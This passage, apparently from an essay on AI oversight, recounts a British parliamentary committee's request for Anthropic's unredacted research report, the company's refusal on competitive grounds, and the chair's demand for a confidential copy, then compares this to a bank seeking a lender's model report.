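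A British parliamentary committee has already run into this problem. It asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on the company's research, and on December 4 Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the redacted information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Parliament could still see information withheld from the public, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A bank that depends on the lender's model could make a similar request, and read the full report under a confidentiality agreement without keeping a copy.
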